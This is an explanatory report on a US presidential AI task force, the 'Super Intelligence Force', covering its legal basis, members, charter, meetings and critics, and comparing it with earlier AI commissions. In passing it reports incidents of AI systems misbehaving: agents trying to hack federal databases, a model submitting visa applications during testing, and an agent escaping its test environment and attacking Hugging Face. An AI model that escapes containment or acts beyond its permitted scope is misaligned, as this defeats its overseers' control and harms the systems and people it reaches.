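# Government task forces on superintelligence: assessing AI's risks, its opportunities and the federal role in oversight

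## What an AI task force is and what it is asked to decide

An AI task force is a temporary body that a government sets up to coordinate its work on artificial intelligence, or to report on a question about it, by a deadline. Governments tend to create one when AI is developing faster than ordinary policymaking, or when so many departments have a stake in it that none can speak for the others. The members gather evidence, hear from companies and their critics, and write recommendations. The task force then usually dissolves, and others decide what to do with its report.

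The United States now has an AI task force at work, the Super Intelligence Force ("the Force" from here on), which President Donald Trump announced on 4 October 2026 (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Jay Clayton, who leads the Force, heads the US intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence. He has 120 days to deliver a report. The Force's name does not mean what an AI researcher would take it to mean.

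### Superintelligence and "Super Intelligence"

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable in existence. A model at the frontier this year will probably not be there next year. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train frontier models, which are the source of most of the worry behind recent government inquiries.

Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, so a model could outdo every living mathematician and still not qualify. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes an appeal from early December 2026 in which OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman still wrote of approaching superintelligence, not of having reached it.

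US agencies must now call AI of every kind "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Trump imposed the term on 29 September 2026 through Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), whose full text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order defines the term using federal law's existing definition of artificial intelligence. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a law firm's briefing, summarises that definition as covering any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans set. This includes a bank's fraud filter and software that recommends films.

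Trump objected to the word "artificial", telling the UN General Assembly that it makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The Hindustan Times attributed the change to AI's poor public image and cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails. A week before the order, Croxton (2026) had pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the new name was already a technical term.

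Agencies have adopted the term "super intelligence" without changing their work. On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, and its existing programs continue under the new name, as The Vanguard USA (2026) reported. The Marine Corps told its personnel that the term covers the same technologies as before and that the rules on security, privacy and responsible use have not changed. STL.News (2026) cautioned readers on the day of the Force's announcement that the terminology did not signal a new, superhuman kind of AI. A government body with "Super Intelligence" in its title may therefore be studying superintelligence, chatbots or fraud filters, and one has to read its mandate to find out which.

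The meaning may still change, because the same order gave the President's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to send Trump draft legislation with a federal definition of Super Intelligence. The draft must come with an assessment of whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing one, and with any matching amendments to other statutes. No proposal had become public by early December. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, since the order does not require him to publish the draft, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out.

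The draft matters more than the rebranding because existing laws depend on the definition. If Congress narrowed or broadened it, those laws would cover fewer or more products. The order also contains a tension, because Trump wants a definition that reflects the remarkable abilities of today's best systems, while his agencies for now use the term even for fraud filters. If Congress takes his aim seriously, the agencies won't be able to keep using the term that broadly.

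### Five kinds of body

A body's powers depend mostly on who created it and who sits on it, and its title is a poor guide to them. The Federal Register's *Executive Order No. 14365. Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued that December, provides for a "Task Force" to challenge state AI laws in court, which makes it a litigation team rather than an inquiry. The charter is a better guide because it states a body's purpose, members, duties and end date.

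The Force is an interagency task force, a body created by a president and made up of officials from several departments. Such a body needs no new law and can start work within days. Trump's announcement gave the Force no broad enforcement powers of its own, STL.News noted. But its members keep the powers of their regular posts, so the group can have more influence than its formal mandate suggests. Andrew Ferguson, one of its leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

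Outside advisory committees include people who do not work for the government. The best-known American example is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a standing panel of scientists and executives. A committee with even one member who is not a federal employee generally falls under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which, as Marchsteiner explains in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, sets rules on transparency, balanced membership and open meetings. The act's definition of an advisory committee, in the US Code on govinfo, excludes bodies made up wholly of federal employees. A group of agency heads may therefore meet in private, even though it has far more power than a panel of professors that must generally meet in the open.

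An act of the legislature sets a statutory commission's membership, powers, budget and reporting date. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence this way in 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) counts more than 170 commissions set up by Congress since 1989. For this count, it defines a commission as a temporary, independent body that must report to Congress and has at least some members chosen by legislators. Presidential commissions typically report only to the President. A statutory commission takes longer to start because a bill has to pass first, but a president who dislikes its direction cannot abolish it by order. Critics suspect that legislators also use commissions to take credit for addressing a controversy without taking a position on it.

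Legislators can also conduct the inquiry themselves, as the bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence did in 2024. Unlike outside experts, its members could vote on the bills they recommended, but they still had to get those bills through the standing committees, which tend to protect their jurisdiction. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming House committee leaders lobbying against a proposed select panel on AI to protect theirs.

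Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023 was a government technical team, a rarer type. It hired researchers to test models directly instead of relying on what companies said about them. The nearest equivalent in the United States is a standing unit, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Such a team produces evidence that the other four kinds of body mostly have to get from others.

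### The four questions

A task force usually has to answer four questions, however its mandate is worded: what the systems can do, what could go wrong, what could be gained, and what the national government should do about it. The last three are explicit in the Force's mandate, which requires Clayton's group to examine risks and opportunities and recommend a federal role. A task force must answer the first whether or not it is written down, because nobody can judge the danger of an AI system that breaks into computers, or its value to the people defending them, without knowing how well it can break in.

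The first three questions concern facts and forecasts. More testing, better data or more time can improve the answers, though a deadline may not allow any of these. Two members who agree on every fact may still answer the fourth differently, if one of them is more worried by a small chance of catastrophe than by a slower arrival of new medicines, or trusts federal agencies less. A task force that presents its answer to the fourth question as though it followed from the other three conceals the choice it made.

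The fourth question is also partly legal. A recommendation is only useful to somebody with the authority to carry it out, and in the United States that authority is divided among several institutions.

### What a president can order, and what takes a law

An executive order is a written directive from the President, mostly to people who work for the executive branch. The Constitution does not mention executive orders. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) sets out the accepted rule that an order has legal force only if it rests on the President's powers under Article II or on a power that Congress has delegated. The National Constitution Center's *Defining the President’s Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders* quotes the rule from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills.

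A president can still do a good deal alone. He can create a task force, tell agencies what to study and reorder their priorities. He cannot make new law by order, but he can use powers that Congress granted long ago for other purposes. The Conference Board's *Types of Presidential Actions* gives the example of President Bush, who banned financial transactions with Iraq by executive order after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. An emergency-powers statute of 1977 already allowed him to do so.

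Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, illustrates how orders on AI tend to instruct government employees but only encourage companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order requires federal prosecutors to give priority to AI-assisted cybercrime and agencies to build a framework through which companies can disclose their models. It encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026); earlier drafts had set 90 days.

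An invitation from the White House carries some weight. Arnold & Porter warns companies that if they break a public promise about safety, they can face claims under existing law, for instance for deceptive practices.

Trump could make his own agencies write "Super Intelligence" with one signature. In late November he said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates publicly traded companies, would soon make the term mandatory. But according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a binding requirement would probably take a formal rulemaking, including a cost-benefit analysis, and could then face a First Amendment challenge for compelling speech.

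New legal duties for private companies, or a new regulator with power over them, generally require a statute unless Congress has already delegated the power. Hashim and colleagues report that three proposals in Congress in December 2026 would create such a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A statute is also harder to undo than an executive order, because it takes another act of Congress or a court to undo it. President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI safety on 30 October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

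A state can regulate AI companies that do business there unless the Constitution or a federal law prevents it. California did so in 2025 with a law on the safety practices of frontier developers. Congress can override such laws with a federal one, which lawyers call preemption. A president has weaker tools, so the order of December 2025 directs government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to review them. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress after the November 2026 elections, which gave Democrats full control of six more state governments. The states may therefore settle part of a national task force's fourth question before it publishes its report.

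### Why a report binds nobody

Suppose a task force recommends that AI companies notify the government within three days whenever one of their models breaks into a computer system without permission. The report would not bind any company, and others would decide whether to act on it. The President could order an agency to set up an inbox for these notices and ask companies to use it. An agency with suitable authority under an existing statute could start writing a rule. Requiring every developer in the country to report, with fines for those that don't, would most likely take an act of Congress.

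Under section 1008 of title 5 of the US Code, advisory committees serve "solely for advisory functions" unless a statute or the President provides otherwise, and the President or a federal officer makes the decisions. Similarly, the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress in most cases has no obligation to act on a statutory commission's work, or even to respond to it.

Congress has occasionally limited its own choices in advance. Five times it empowered a commission to list military bases to close or reorganise, and set fast-track procedures for considering the list so that members could not bargain over the bases in their own districts. The lists had force because of statutes Congress had passed before anyone knew which bases would be listed.

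Otherwise, an advisory body can count on a reply at most. When a presidential advisory committee makes a public report, section 1005, as published on govinfo, gives the President or his delegate one year to report on the response to its recommendations. A task force made up only of federal officials falls outside the act, so its members are not entitled to such a reply from the President who appointed them.

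## The Super Intelligence Force and its 120 days

In September 2026 President Trump said that he would set up an "AI Force" and appoint an AI czar, the informal title for an official who coordinates AI policy across the government. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had tried to hack into federal databases, and calls for guardrails were growing, according to WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). Trump preferred to let the industry police itself. On 29 September he hosted AI executives at the White House, where he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("the Accord"), a voluntary pledge of outside audits and internal controls. He announced the Force on 4 October in a post on Truth Social, his social media platform.

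The post, reprinted in RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026), gives the Force two aims: to keep America ahead in the technology and to protect Americans' interests. The Force is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power grids. Its leaders report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* points out that the post contains no timeline and does not specify the Force's authority. Clayton disclosed the 120-day deadline in an interview that the Wall Street Journal published the day before the announcement.

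### The legal basis

Trump had signed Executive Order 14434, which imposed the term "Super Intelligence", that same week. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), the order deals with terminology, and Trump announced the Force separately. The Force is therefore based on the President's post and a charter that its members adopted on 15 October, rather than on the order.

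That is a light foundation. Trump could dissolve the Force with another post, and no law would oblige a successor to continue its work.

### Who sits on it

Clayton chairs the Force. He became Director of National Intelligence on 3 August 2026, after serving as the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan and, in Trump's first term, as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The charter gives him three vice chairs, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency.

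Michael was previously chief business officer of Uber, and Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The biographies in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* show that all four leaders have law degrees and none has worked as an AI researcher, so they will have to rely on others for technical judgments.

The other members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Two people from outside the government also take part: Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI czar until his temporary government appointment ran out. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, counts Sacks as part of the Force, while the Hindustan Times describes him and Rice as external participants. If the two only attend as guests, the Force can probably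 meet in private, but if they are members, the open-meeting rules for advisory committees could apply.

Trump's choice of an intelligence chief as chair may affect what the Force recommends to the President, because Clayton's own agencies have a stake in who evaluates advanced models. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that US intelligence agencies had been seeking a larger role in those evaluations. That role would overlap with the work of the Commerce Department's CAISI.

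The members also disagree about how serious the problem is. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the Force's task as reconciling fiercely divided factions in the Cabinet. The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton* reports that Bessent had just called AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist and unhelpful, and said that the people at the labs had to accept responsibility. Clayton was more guarded at his confirmation hearing in July, where he called AI a "game changer" and said that when something is both an opportunity and a threat, "you better get your arms around it".

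### What the charter requires

No official text of the charter appears to be public, so outsiders know it through the press, chiefly the Wall Street Journal. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* repeats part of the Journal's account, and the Hindustan Times summarizes the charter more fully, drawing on several media reports. The Journal cited the charter in early October, twelve days before the Force adopted it, so its reporters presumably worked from a draft, and the final version may differ.

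By these accounts the report to the President must cover:

- the risks of AI
- cybersecurity
- civil liberties
- standards for advanced models
- the possible consequences of excessive regulation

The study of risks extends to financial services, energy, transportation, agriculture, emergency services, biosecurity and the water supply. The Force must also review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks" (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards), and recommend how agencies could respond better under their existing authorities.

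The list makes excessive regulation a separate topic but covers the consequences of regulating too little only under the general heading of risks. The Force can still treat both at length, but this structure makes it easier to conclude that regulation should be limited.

The charter is also unclear about whether the Force should recommend new laws. The phrase about existing authorities suggests that the report will not call for legislation, but the charter reportedly has the Force examine whether AI labs should have a legal duty to notify the government of security incidents, which would most likely require a statute. Clayton told the Journal that the Force would review current law and consider what Congress might do, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, which he says would hold the country back in its competition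 with China, so the Force will have to ask him to change his mind if it concludes that labs need a legal duty to report.

### When the 120 days end

Reports from the day of the announcement said the Force had 120 days but did not say when the count began. Counted from 4 October, the period ends on 1 February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the count began when the charter was adopted on 15 October, which makes the deadline 12 February. The later date is better supported because the President's post contained no deadline and Gold relied on an announcement that the Force shared first with her publication.

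The eleven days between the two dates could be useful, because several of the companies' commitments under the Accord fall due on 31 January and a report due on 1 February could hardly take the results into account. Either way, Democrats will hold both houses of Congress when the report arrives.

None of the accounts of the charter mentions an extension, but Trump could almost certainly grant one, since no statute sets the deadline and it binds only officials who work for him. Wiles also receives the report, but any power she has over the date comes from him. A late report would carry no legal penalty. The accounts also don't say that the Force must publish its report, so the President could receive it on time and keep it private.

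### The meetings so far

At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted the charter and agreed to commission a study from PCAST, the President's panel of outside science advisers. The study will evaluate risk in three areas:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those that can serve harmful as well as beneficial ends
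- "model control and accountability", which the White House did not define but which presumably concerns whether developers can keep their systems in check and who answers for it when they fail

PCAST can supply some of the technical knowledge that the Force's leaders lack. But its three areas cover only part of the charter and leave out civil liberties and the effects of overregulation, so the Force will need other evidence on both. PCAST also has little time, because it must finish early enough for the Force to use its findings. The reports of the meeting give no date for the study.

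The members also decided to develop a system for labs to warn the government early about incidents, and to form a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection across the Justice Department, the FTC and other agencies. They did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to the White House account that NDTV reports. They promised to consult civil liberties advocates, consumer groups, industry and state law enforcement agencies.

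The leaders have divided the work. Clayton runs a working group on the Accord with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the President on cybersecurity policy. Michael is building the system for incident reports, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Ferguson handles law enforcement and consumer protection, which is close to his regular job, and Kupor handles infrastructure and jobs. The charter's reported topics do not include employment, although fear of widespread job losses is one of the main reasons AI became an election issue.

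That same week, the four leaders warned AI companies that slow notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The warning followed the disclosure that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. The Force has no known power to punish companies that ignore the warning, but Ferguson's FTC can take its own enforcement action.

On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which will work with Clayton against criminal and foreign misuse of the technology, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The department's unit is separate from the similarly named Super Intelligence Force.

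The Force met again on 12 November to discuss how to get banks, energy companies, emergency services and other critical sectors to report cyberattacks carried out with AI. Michael described progress towards national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents. The members also considered ways for infrastructure operators to disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already gave some protection to companies that shared such information, but the law was then due to expire in December.

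Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026) observed that the government's statement about the meeting did not specify whether reporting would be voluntary, which sectors it would cover, or whether the new legal protection would replace the 2015 law or add to it. The press reported no decisions or timetable. A president cannot alone shield a company from private lawsuits under existing statutes, so the Force will probably need Congress if it wants to offer operators that protection.

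On 3 December, members of the Force met representatives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX to discuss how the companies would carry out the Accord. They agreed on dates for several controls, the first at the end of December and the rest at the end of January. Both sides also repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography pose no immediate and widespread threat, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

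This meeting took the Force beyond what was originally announced. In October, El Cronista found nothing that gave the Force a role in enforcing the Accord. The pledge is voluntary, so the Force still has no legal means of enforcing it, but its members now hold the companies to a schedule. They are therefore helping to run the self-regulation that their report is supposed to assess. This will let them see closely whether the companies keep their promises, but it will also give them a reason to hope that they do.

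By 6 December the Force had used 52 of its 120 days, counting from the adoption of the charter, and had published no findings.

### Criticisms and answers

Much of the early criticism concerned what the Force lacks. On the day of the announcement, Stan (2026) wrote in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it had no statutory authority, no budget and no place in government. The missing budget may be the least serious gap, because members of an interagency task force can lend it staff from their own departments. It would matter more if the Force wanted to test models or commission large studies, but so far it has turned to PCAST instead.

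House Democrat Lori Trahan said that the initiative had no durable strategy backed by Congress, and her fellow House Democrat Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as public relations. Trahan's complaint is accurate, since Congress never voted on the Force, but it would be a weaker argument against holding an inquiry at all, because Congress might legislate better with a report in hand. Gottheimer's question will remain open at least until the Force reports.

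Clayton replies that oversight will develop through discussion with the industry. He points to finance, where the SEC and the Federal Reserve worked out models for managing risk together with the firms they regulate. The comparison is partly apt, because regulators rarely understand a fast-moving business as well as the people in it. But the SEC and the Federal Reserve had statutory powers throughout those discussions. The Federal Reserve could restrict the business of a bank that refused to cooperate, while the Force has no comparable power over an AI company that leaves the Accord.

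He also argues that speed protects the country. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Journal, because falling behind would increase the dangers from America's adversaries and leading would make them easier to deal with. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that China will use advanced AI against the United States, but it does much less to address the fear that American companies will lose control of their own models. America's lead over China did not prevent an OpenAI agent from breaking out of its testing environment over the summer and attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

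Not all of the Force's supporters see such incidents as a reason for it to exist. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) welcomed a body that would confront threats without stifling innovation, but said that talk of imminent rogue-AI attacks is often based more on science fiction than on the technology. The Force has taken the possibility more seriously, since it made model control one of PCAST's three subjects. RealClearPolitics' *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026) excerpts an early December argument by Frances Townsend, a homeland security adviser to President George W. Bush, who supports the Force as a chance to strengthen national security.

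The Force represents one party, as even the friendly outlet RedState noticed. Its article praised the announcement and called the inclusion of a Pentagon official prudent, but joked that apparently no Democrats had qualified. Clayton has defended the team by citing its "diverse skill sets", which doesn't address the lack of Democrats. A president who forms a task force from his own senior officials will nearly always end up with members of his own party, so its makeup is no sign of unusual partisanship. The lack of Democrats will matter when a recommendation needs a statute, because it must pass a Congress that Democrats control and no Democrat will have helped write it.

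The most practical objection to the Force is that it appears to leave out the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that is the government's usual point of contact for companies that run critical infrastructure. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported in early November that CISA had been missing from public discussion of the Force, and that experts thought the group could have trouble working with those companies without it. Ten days later, the Force held a meeting on working with them. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the Force is supposed to coordinate with the Department of Homeland Security. But bank and utility executives deciding whether to report an attack would probably rather call an agency they know.

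Ferguson's double role raises a related difficulty. Stan noted that Ferguson's FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the Force must work with, as well as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The investigation concerns AI agents that escaped their testing environments, the kind of incident Michael wants labs to report early. Ferguson's presence lets the Force credibly threaten companies that hide such incidents, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to say as little as possible unless the Force can assure them that Ferguson will not use a prompt report to Michael as evidence.

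## Setting the mandate, the deadline, the members and the powers

Many of the Force's difficulties follow from decisions that Trump and his advisers made before its first meeting. The decisions about what to ask such a body, how long to give it, whom to appoint and what powers to grant all limit one another. A panel with 30 days cannot wait for its members to get security clearances, and an American panel that includes company executives will usually have to meet in public.

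The table sets the Force beside six other mandates from the United States, Britain and Canada.

| Body | Legal basis | Start | Due | Length | Members | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) | Section 1051 of the defence authorization act for 2019 | 13 August 2018 | October 2020, later moved to March 2021 | About 26 months, extended to 31 | 15, of whom leaders of congressional committees chose 12 | Public reports to the President and Congress, with an optional classified annex |
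| Frontier AI Taskforce (Britain) | Government announcement | 24 April 2023 | None | Open-ended; became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 | An outside chair, hired researchers and an advisory board | No set report; research on frontier models and tests of them |
| House Bipartisan Task Force on AI | Joint announcement by the Speaker and the Democratic leader | 20 February 2024 | None stated | Ten months in practice | 24 representatives, 12 from each party | A report with principles, recommendations and bipartisan proposals |
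| Drafters of the AI Action Plan | Executive Order 14179 | 23 January 2025 | 22 July 2025 | 180 days | Three presidential advisers, working with other officials | An action plan for the President |
| AI Strategy Task Force (Canada) | Ministerial announcement | October 2025 | End of October 2025 | 30 days | 27 people from companies, universities and other organisations | Recommendations for a new national strategy |
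| AI Futures Steering Committee (Pentagon) | Section 1535 of the defence authorization act for 2026 | By 1 April 2026 | 31 January 2027 | Ten months | Senior defence officials and military officers | A report to Congress's defence committees |
| The Force | The President's post and a charter | 15 October 2026 | 12 February 2027 | 120 days | Senior officials and two outside participants | A report to the President |

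The Pentagon's committee is the least known of these. Congress told the Defense Department to create it and to work out how the military should prepare for AI more advanced than any now in use, including artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks). The committee's report is due twelve days before the Force's and goes to Congress, so legislators should get at least a military assessment of advanced AI even if Trump keeps the Force's report to himself.

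### The question

A mandate can determine a group's conclusion before it gathers any evidence. Executive Order 14179 made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave the President's advisers 180 days to write a plan to achieve this. The order also revoked earlier AI policies that Trump regarded as barriers to innovation. The advisers could choose how to stay ahead, but they could not conclude that some of those barriers were worth keeping even if they slowed AI development.

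An elected president may properly pick a goal and ask his staff how to reach it. But the resulting plan is not independent evidence that the goal was right or that the revoked policies did harm.

Congress gave NSCAI a similarly one-sided question in 2018, when it asked the commission to consider the "methods and means necessary to advance the development" of AI for national security. But the list of topics was broader. *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a set of NSCAI's slides, shows that Congress also asked about ethics and the risks of military AI, including the risk of escalating a conflict. A final item covered anything else the commissioners thought relevant to the common defence. A clause like that lets members widen their main question without asking permission if they think it is too narrow.

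Members who are free to propose binding limits may still choose not to. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that NSCAI's final report recommended safeguards such as risk assessments and an independent auditor but did not propose that Congress enact binding limits on the use of AI. The wording of the mandate may have contributed to this omission, though the commissioners were free to propose limits and may have disagreed with EPIC.

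The House task force had two versions of its mandate on its first day. The Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024) announced that the task force would examine how Congress could keep America in the lead while considering guardrails "that may be appropriate", which makes leadership a fixed aim and guardrails optional. In the same announcement, Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair, promised a report on the "regulatory standards and congressional actions needed", which assumes that some are needed. The Force's mandate is closer to the first version because it also treats American leadership as a fixed aim.

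A mandate can also assume too much in the other direction. If a legislature asks a panel how the government should license frontier models, it has already decided on licensing. The panel could report that existing law is good enough only by disobeying its instructions.

Drafters can check a mandate by listing the answers that informed people defend and asking whether the members could give each one without departing from their instructions. On incident reports, a mandate that passes might ask, "What would the public gain and lose if federal law required AI companies to report serious incidents, if the government only asked them to, and if it did neither?" The members would then have to consider the gains and losses from every option, including doing nothing. A single word can also prejudge the answer. The Force's charter reportedly refers to "excessive" regulation, which no panel could find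 to be a good idea because "excessive" already means too much. "The effects of regulation and of its absence" would cover the same subject without prejudging it.

### The deadline

Appointments took up most of the time NSCAI had for its first report. Congress created the commission on 13 August 2018 and wanted an initial report within 180 days, by early February 2019. The full membership became public only on 18 January, according to C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019). By then 158 days had passed, more than the Force has for its entire inquiry. The commissioners first met as a whole on 11 March, and their slides listed the first report as due in May. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, a court ruling on access to the commission's records, McFadden (2019) noted that the first two reports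 were both late.

It is better to count the deadline from the members' first meeting, as the Force appears to have done. The Force also avoided the long wait for members, because Trump filled it mostly with people who already worked for him.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, gave his 27-member task force a month to consult their networks and draft recommendations, while the government ran a public consultation. He called it a "national sprint". A month is enough for experts to write down what they already think, which can be useful to a minister who must decide soon. Joel Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo, liked the urgency, even though he called such a timetable "almost unheard of". But a month leaves no time to test a model or commission a study. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, wrote that consulting one's networks sounded like "insider networking".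 The deadline makes that hard to avoid, because members have little time to seek out people they don't already know.

A 30-day panel of outsiders would barely be workable in the United States. Federal rules require an advisory committee to announce a meeting at least 15 days ahead, so half the panel's time would pass before its members could meet.

The Force's 120 days come to about 17 weeks. Drafting the report and getting every department to agree to it might take five or six weeks, though this is a guess and not a pessimistic one. That would leave about 11 weeks for evidence, enough for several hearings, a round of written comments, and tests by a standing unit such as CAISI on models it can already access. Eleven weeks is too short to recruit a technical staff, negotiate new access to a company's systems and then do a long study. The main danger of such a short deadline is that the members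 run out of time to write their own proposals and adopt ones an agency or company has already prepared.

The AI Action Plan took 181 days, one more than the order allowed. It drew on more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), and ran to 23 pages, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*. So 180 days is ample time to collect public comments, though a short document can't show how the drafters used so many. Appointments again took up part of the schedule, since the Senate did not confirm Michael Kratsios, whose office led the work, until 25 March 2025, two months after the order.

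The House task force had no stated deadline, but it had to finish before the term of the House elected in 2022 ended in January 2025. A deadline set by the election calendar is firmer than one set by a charter because no chair can extend it. The task force reported in December 2024, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations.

A body with two years or more has time, which the others lack, to publish preliminary judgments and hear responses before it settles its advice. NSCAI was able to do this, and in its first year it also received more than 100 briefings and its working groups met monthly. Even so, a 2019 C4ISRNET article asked whether 22 months and $10 million were enough to shape the future of AI and answered "Probably not". Congress soon agreed that the commission needed more time and extended it by a year.

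Findings about AI age quickly, and by the end of a long inquiry the people who asked for them may be gone. Trump signed the act that created NSCAI, but Joe Biden was President when it finished. Interim reports are a partial remedy, because they give the original sponsors something to act on.

How long a task force should run depends on what its sponsor still needs to find out. A month suits a decision for which the evidence exists and only has to be collected. In 120 days, officials can work out what existing law allows their agencies to do and where those powers end. Designing a new regulator takes longer, and a 120-day task force that tries it will probably produce an outline that leaves out the hard parts.

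### The members

Officials who serve on a task force can carry out what they agree on. The National Science and Technology Council, a Cabinet-level body that coordinates research policy, set up a Select Committee on AI with ten listed seats, all for federal offices. If its members agree on a way to share government data, each can tell their own staff to do it. Officials also tend to have security clearances and can meet at short notice. But they are assessing a system they are part of. The head of an agency will seldom recommend that another agency take over its work, or volunteer that their own agency missed something.

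Legislators who serve on a task force can later vote for the bills it recommends. Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, each appointed 12 members to the House task force, most of them from committees that would handle AI bills. Neither party could outvote the other, so whatever the group recommended had some support from both. However, members of a group split this way are likely to soften or drop the questions on which the parties differ most. GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force* noted that the task force would not write legislation itself. Few legislators have technical training, though Obernolte has a graduate degree in AI.

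Industry executives know the technology but have a stake in the advice they give. Inside Defense reported that executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle sat on NSCAI, which advised the government on military uses of AI, with former security officials and academics. When they joined, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle were competing for a contract worth up to $10 billion to supply the Pentagon with cloud computing, on which the military could run AI. The chair, Eric Schmidt, had been chief executive of Google. Records that EPIC obtained show that he filed a 38-page ethics disclosure, though disclosing an interest doesn't remove it.

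In AI, the scientists who might replace industry members on a commission often work in industry themselves. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had been president of the field's main scientific association, and Andrew Moore of Google had been dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. Excluding them and their industry colleagues would have made the commission more independent but less knowledgeable.

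A panel of scientists with no company ties can still be biased if the sponsor picks them for their views. In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright formed a Climate Working Group of five scientists who, according to Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025), "contradicted established research". An AI minister could as easily pick five researchers who all expect catastrophe, or five who all dismiss it.

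Canada had the most open argument about the balance of its task force's membership. Scassa called the task force "skewed towards industry voices and the adoption of AI technologies", according to CityNews' *Experts says Ottawa’s new AI task force is skewed towards industry* (2025). She found no experts on labour or the environment and few on ethics or social science. She said only three of the 27 members had been told to work on safe AI and public trust. A coalition of cultural organisations told members of Parliament that it was disappointed to have no seat, given the threat AI poses to its sector.

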